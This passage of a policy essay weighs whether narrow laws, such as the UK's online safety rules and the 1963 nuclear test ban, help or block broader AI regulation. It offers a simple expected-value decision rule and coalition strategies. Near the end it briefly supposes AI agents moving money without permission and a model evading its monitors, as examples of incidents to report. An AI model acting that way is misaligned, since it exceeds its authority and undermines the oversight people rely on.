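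The later laws can't be credited entirely to the first one either. In the government's consultation, nine in ten parents supported a social media ban for under-16s, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026). A government facing that much demand might have acted even without the 2023 Act.

### Objections about privacy and speech

Expanding a law can also restrict more people. Like age limits on chatbots, the social media ban means companies must check adults' ages too. The government says many adults will not need a new check, for example because they have held an account for more than 16 years. Others will have to prove their age, perhaps by letting software estimate it from their face. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*, some 16- and 17-year-olds may need to get photo identification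 to use services legally open to them.

In a poll of 2,155 social media users commissioned by the privacy group Big Brother Watch, 52 percent said they would probably leave their main platform if it demanded a photo of a passport or driving licence. Biometric Update, which covers the identity-checking industry, objected in *How Big Brother Watch turned an age check into a social media* that the poll had left out facial age estimation, which requires no document. People also often threaten to leave a service and then stay. But 73 percent had little or no confidence that an outside company would keep their document secure, and that worry would remain even if they stayed.

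The harm to speech is harder to measure. At least one cycling forum announced that it would close because it could not afford to comply. The Act also contains a power that could force encrypted messaging services to scan private messages. Ministers said in 2023 that they would not use it until scanning was technically feasible, but they left the power in the law.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, observed that privacy, free speech and proportionality were prominent when Parliament debated the original Act but have since become less so. Path dependence would predict this narrowing, because each new restriction looks modest beside the ones people already accept. Yet even a law that has grown for years may not be secure. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act, and the party Reform UK has promised to do so.

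### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive fallout around the world. Protesters wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but fear of fallout brought in many people who had no view on military strategy. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had first discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on how to detect and inspect underground ones.

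The treaty dealt with most of the danger that had frightened the public. The United Nations notes that a fully contained underground explosion releases negligible fallout compared with one in the atmosphere. But the weapons programmes continued. By official counts, the United States carried out 839 underground tests and the Soviet Union 496. Most of the American ones and nearly all of the Soviet ones came after the treaty. The yearly total never again reached the record of 178 set in 1962, according to Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?*

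The share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1964, according to Gallup polls reproduced in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud*. The first poll came four years before the treaty, so other events may have caused part of the drop. The protests also continued for a time. About half a million people in twenty countries joined the Easter marches of 1964, more than twice as many as in 1962.

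The movement began to shrink in the mid-1960s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives several reasons. Some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Others, like much of the public, thought the treaty and friendlier relations with the Soviet Union meant the crisis was over. Many turned to opposing the Vietnam War, which would probably have drawn them away from the movement whatever the treaty's terms. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) considered the most comforting explanation, that people worried less because the danger had diminished. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *when the left turned its back on nuclear disarmament*, Boyer did not accept it, even though governments had agreed to more treaties in those years.

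A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. A complete ban had already failed in 1963, when public pressure was strong, so the narrow win may not have blocked the broader one. Arms control also continued after public protests subsided. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Stix and Maas credit the 1972 treaty to a network of scientists who agreed on concrete goals and built links with policymakers and with Soviet scientists.

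The British and nuclear cases differ in two ways that may matter for AI. Britain's law left a regulator with a reason to ask for more powers, while the test ban created no comparable agency. Children also continued to encounter visible harm online after 2023, whereas the treaty removed the part of the nuclear danger that ordinary people could picture, fallout in their milk. A narrow AI law may be most likely to block a broader one if it prevents the incidents that make headlines but leaves the underlying danger in place. Two cases cannot establish this, but advocates could check for it before they accept a compromise.

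### A simple decision rule

A little arithmetic makes the choice clearer. Let p be the chance of winning the narrow law and v its value. Let V be the value of the broader law, and q the chance of getting it if advocates hold out for it. Choosing the narrow route lowers that chance by d. The two routes are then worth:

Holding out = q × V

Narrow route = p × v + (q − d) × V

Subtracting one from the other removes q, so advocates do not need to know how likely the broader law is. They only need to know how much the narrow route would change its chances. The narrow route is better when:

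p × v > d × V

Suppose that the narrow law has a 60 percent chance of passing and is worth 10, while the broader law is worth 100. Pursuing the narrow law then gains 6 on average, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the broader law's chance of passing by less than 6 percentage points.

| Assumption | p × v | d × V | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 points, V = 100 | 6 | 3 | Narrow |
| d = 10 points, V = 100 | 6 | 10 | Hold out |
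| d = −3 points, V = 100 | 6 | −3 | Narrow |
| d = 1 point, V = 1,000 | 6 | 10 | Hold out |

In the third row d is negative, which means that the narrow win makes the broader law more likely. The narrow route is then better even if the first law does almost no good itself. The last row is for someone who values the broader law much more because they think it might prevent human extinction. For them, the narrow route is better only if d is below 0.6 points, a smaller difference than anyone could detect, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether d is positive or negative. This may explain why ControlAI and the advocates of child-safety laws can disagree completely about whether the same campaign helps.

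Urgency can favour either route. If a harm is growing quickly, an early narrow law prevents more of it, so v rises. If v doubles to 20, the narrow route is worth taking up to a d of 12 points. But the broader law may also have a deadline. With v at 10, a narrow campaign might leave the eventual chance of the broader law at 40 percent but lower its chance of passing within three years from 20 percent to 10. If the law would be just as useful later, d is zero and the narrow route is better. If dangerous systems will arrive in three years and the law would be useless after that, d is 10 points and advocates should wait for the broader law.

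The rule also has to include campaigns that fail. Suppose winning the narrow law would lower the chance of the broader one by 8 percentage points because legislators lose interest, and losing would lower it by 3 points because the campaign has used up money and time. With a 60 percent chance of winning, d is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3, or 6 points, and neither route is better. The comparison can also double count benefits. If the broader law would include everything in the narrow one, the narrow win adds value only in the years before the broader law takes effect, or if it never does.

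The hardest number to estimate is d, because nobody can observe the same country with and without its first law. Recent American state laws, for example, are consistent with either a negative or a positive d. After California retreated from SB 1047 to the weaker SB 53, New York adopted California's definitions. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring the yearly independent audits that California's legislators had removed. California's law may have made Illinois's stronger law easier to pass by showing that an AI company could tolerate regulation. Or Illinois might have demanded more than audits if California had not set such a modest example.

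Advocates also have a stake in the answer. A group that has spent years on a narrow bill will want to believe it will lead to broader rules, and a group that raises money for a complete ban has a reason to say the same bill will block them. Before a narrow win, advocates could at least write down what they expect to happen within two years of it, such as a new agency asking for wider powers or former allies leaving the campaign, and then check whether it did.

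### Keeping later options open

Advocates can try to lower d by how they write the first law. A review clause, for example, forces the government to return to the subject. Under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, ministers must report on their progress within three months and present regulations to Parliament within 12, as Osborne Clarke explains. Ministers announced the social media ban less than two months after the Act passed, but they had said they would move faster than the deadlines, so the clause may have made little difference.

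A review guarantees a discussion, but opponents can use it to weaken the law. Much also depends on who has to agree to a change. The test ban treaty's amendment procedure gave the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union a veto each, so other members failed when they tried to use it in 1991 to turn the treaty into a complete ban.

A second method is to define harm broadly from the start. If a law covers serious damage that an AI system causes, whether or not anyone intended it, regulators can deal with both a fraudster's chatbot and an agent that acts against its instructions without a new act. But broad bills are harder to pass. An early version of the Online Safety Bill would have required the largest platforms to address some content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped that part in November 2022 after critics called it a threat to free speech. Parliament can instead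 let ministers extend a law later by regulation, as it did for chatbots. This is faster but allows less scrutiny, and a future minister may extend the law in ways its original supporters would oppose.

The third method concerns the coalition rather than the text. Stix and Maas recommend what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unresolved. They consider it suitable when a problem is urgent and the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. Their examples of possible common ground include military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. A researcher who fears cybercrime and one who fears superintelligence could both support caution about publishing such research.

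Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. The partners may not know where their agreement ends until they disagree over a new question. They may also settle on one policy too early and cut short a conversation that would have led them to a better one. And if they agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", they hide their differences and gain no usable rule. Stix and Maas therefore advise limiting the agreement to specific measures.

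Legislators can split even a specific measure and pass only the part that one partner wants. Suppose that a children's charity, a bank and an AI safety group all want companies to report serious incidents in which an AI system breaks its instructions. The charity is thinking of a chatbot that encourages self-harm, the bank of an agent that moves money without permission, and the safety group of a model that evades its monitors. They can write the bill together without agreeing about extinction. But if legislators offer to pass it only for incidents involving children, the charity could accept and leave the other two with nothing. Ted Cruz made a similar offer in 2025 when he exempted child-safety laws from his moratorium. The partners could protect themselves better by deciding beforehand which offers they would all refuse, but the charity might then have to explain to parents why it turned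 down a law protecting children.
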